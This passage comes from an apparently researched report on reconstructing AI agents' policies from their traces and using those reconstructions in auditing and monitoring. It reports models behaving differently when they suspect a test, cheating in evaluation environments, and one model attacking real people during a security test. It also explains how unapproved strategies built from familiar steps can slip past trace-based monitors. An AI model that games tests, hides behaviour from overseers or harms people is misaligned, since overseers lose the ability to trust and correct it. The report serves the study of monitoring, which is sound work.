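An agent might also conceal part of its policy, for example by cooperating whenever it suspects a test and defecting otherwise. A learner that has only traces from tests would conclude that the agent always cooperates, and further tests would seem to confirm this. As with the combination lock, the other branch stays hidden until something triggers it. Here the trigger is a situation that doesn't look like a test, which a tester may find hard to arrange.

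Some evidence suggests that current models respond to such signs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two of Anthropic's models in an environment that made cheating easy. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the research very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment.

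Anthropic has looked for a similar effect inside Claude Mythos 5.2. According to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company used interpretability tools to review its audit transcripts. In 43% of them, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. cheema objects that the company says little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

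A learner could try to include the agent's suspicion that it is being tested as an internal state in the reconstruction. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, do something similar for simulated pedestrians, some of whom wrongly believe that certain places are closed. A neural network estimates each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from earlier walks, then uses them to predict the current destination. Halfway through a walk, it picked the right one of 24 destinations 36% of the time. Leaving out the beliefs changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point, but including them let the researchers edit them. When they marked a destination as closed in a pedestrian's estimated beliefs, the predicted probability that the pedestrian was going there usually fell.

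The equivalent for a language model would be to ask what the agent would do if it were sure nobody was testing it. But Doering and colleagues trained their network on the pedestrians' true beliefs, which the simulator supplied. No such labels exist for what a language model believes about its situation.

A model's stated beliefs are an unreliable basis for predicting its behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during a security test. In simulated repetitions of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A reconstruction that treated this answer as the model's belief and assumed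 that the model avoids harming real people would predict no attack in those situations.

### Uses in auditing and monitoring

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitoring should reveal mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties monitorability depends on are weakening.

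A recovered automaton could help with the first two. Checking a trace against one takes a tiny fraction of a second, so a monitor could check every run and alert a person when the agent makes an unfamiliar transition, such as calling a payment tool straight after reading an email. When Cho and colleagues randomly replaced 10% of the labels in normal traces, replay fitness distinguished the altered traces from the originals with an AUROC of at least 0.917. Real misbehaviour is likely to be harder to detect than random labels. An auditor could also compare automata from before and after an update to see which behaviours have changed, then examine the affected runs in full.

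An unapproved strategy is harder to detect because an agent can carry it out entirely through familiar steps. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that any trace made up of familiar transitions replays perfectly. If an agent often reads files and often sends messages, the labels won't show that this time it sent a password, so the monitor has to read the messages to detect it.

An automaton also cannot establish that an agent will never do something. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest using formal verification on recovered models, which could prove, for example, that a model never reaches a state in which the agent deletes a backup. Such a proof applies only to the recovered model, and the agent may have a transition that never occurred in the traces. If 1,000 independent runs contain no deletions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the deletion rate is still about 0.3%, or 3,000 deletions in a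 million runs. This limit holds only if the agent behaves in use as it did in the recorded runs, and an agent that recognises tests may behave differently.
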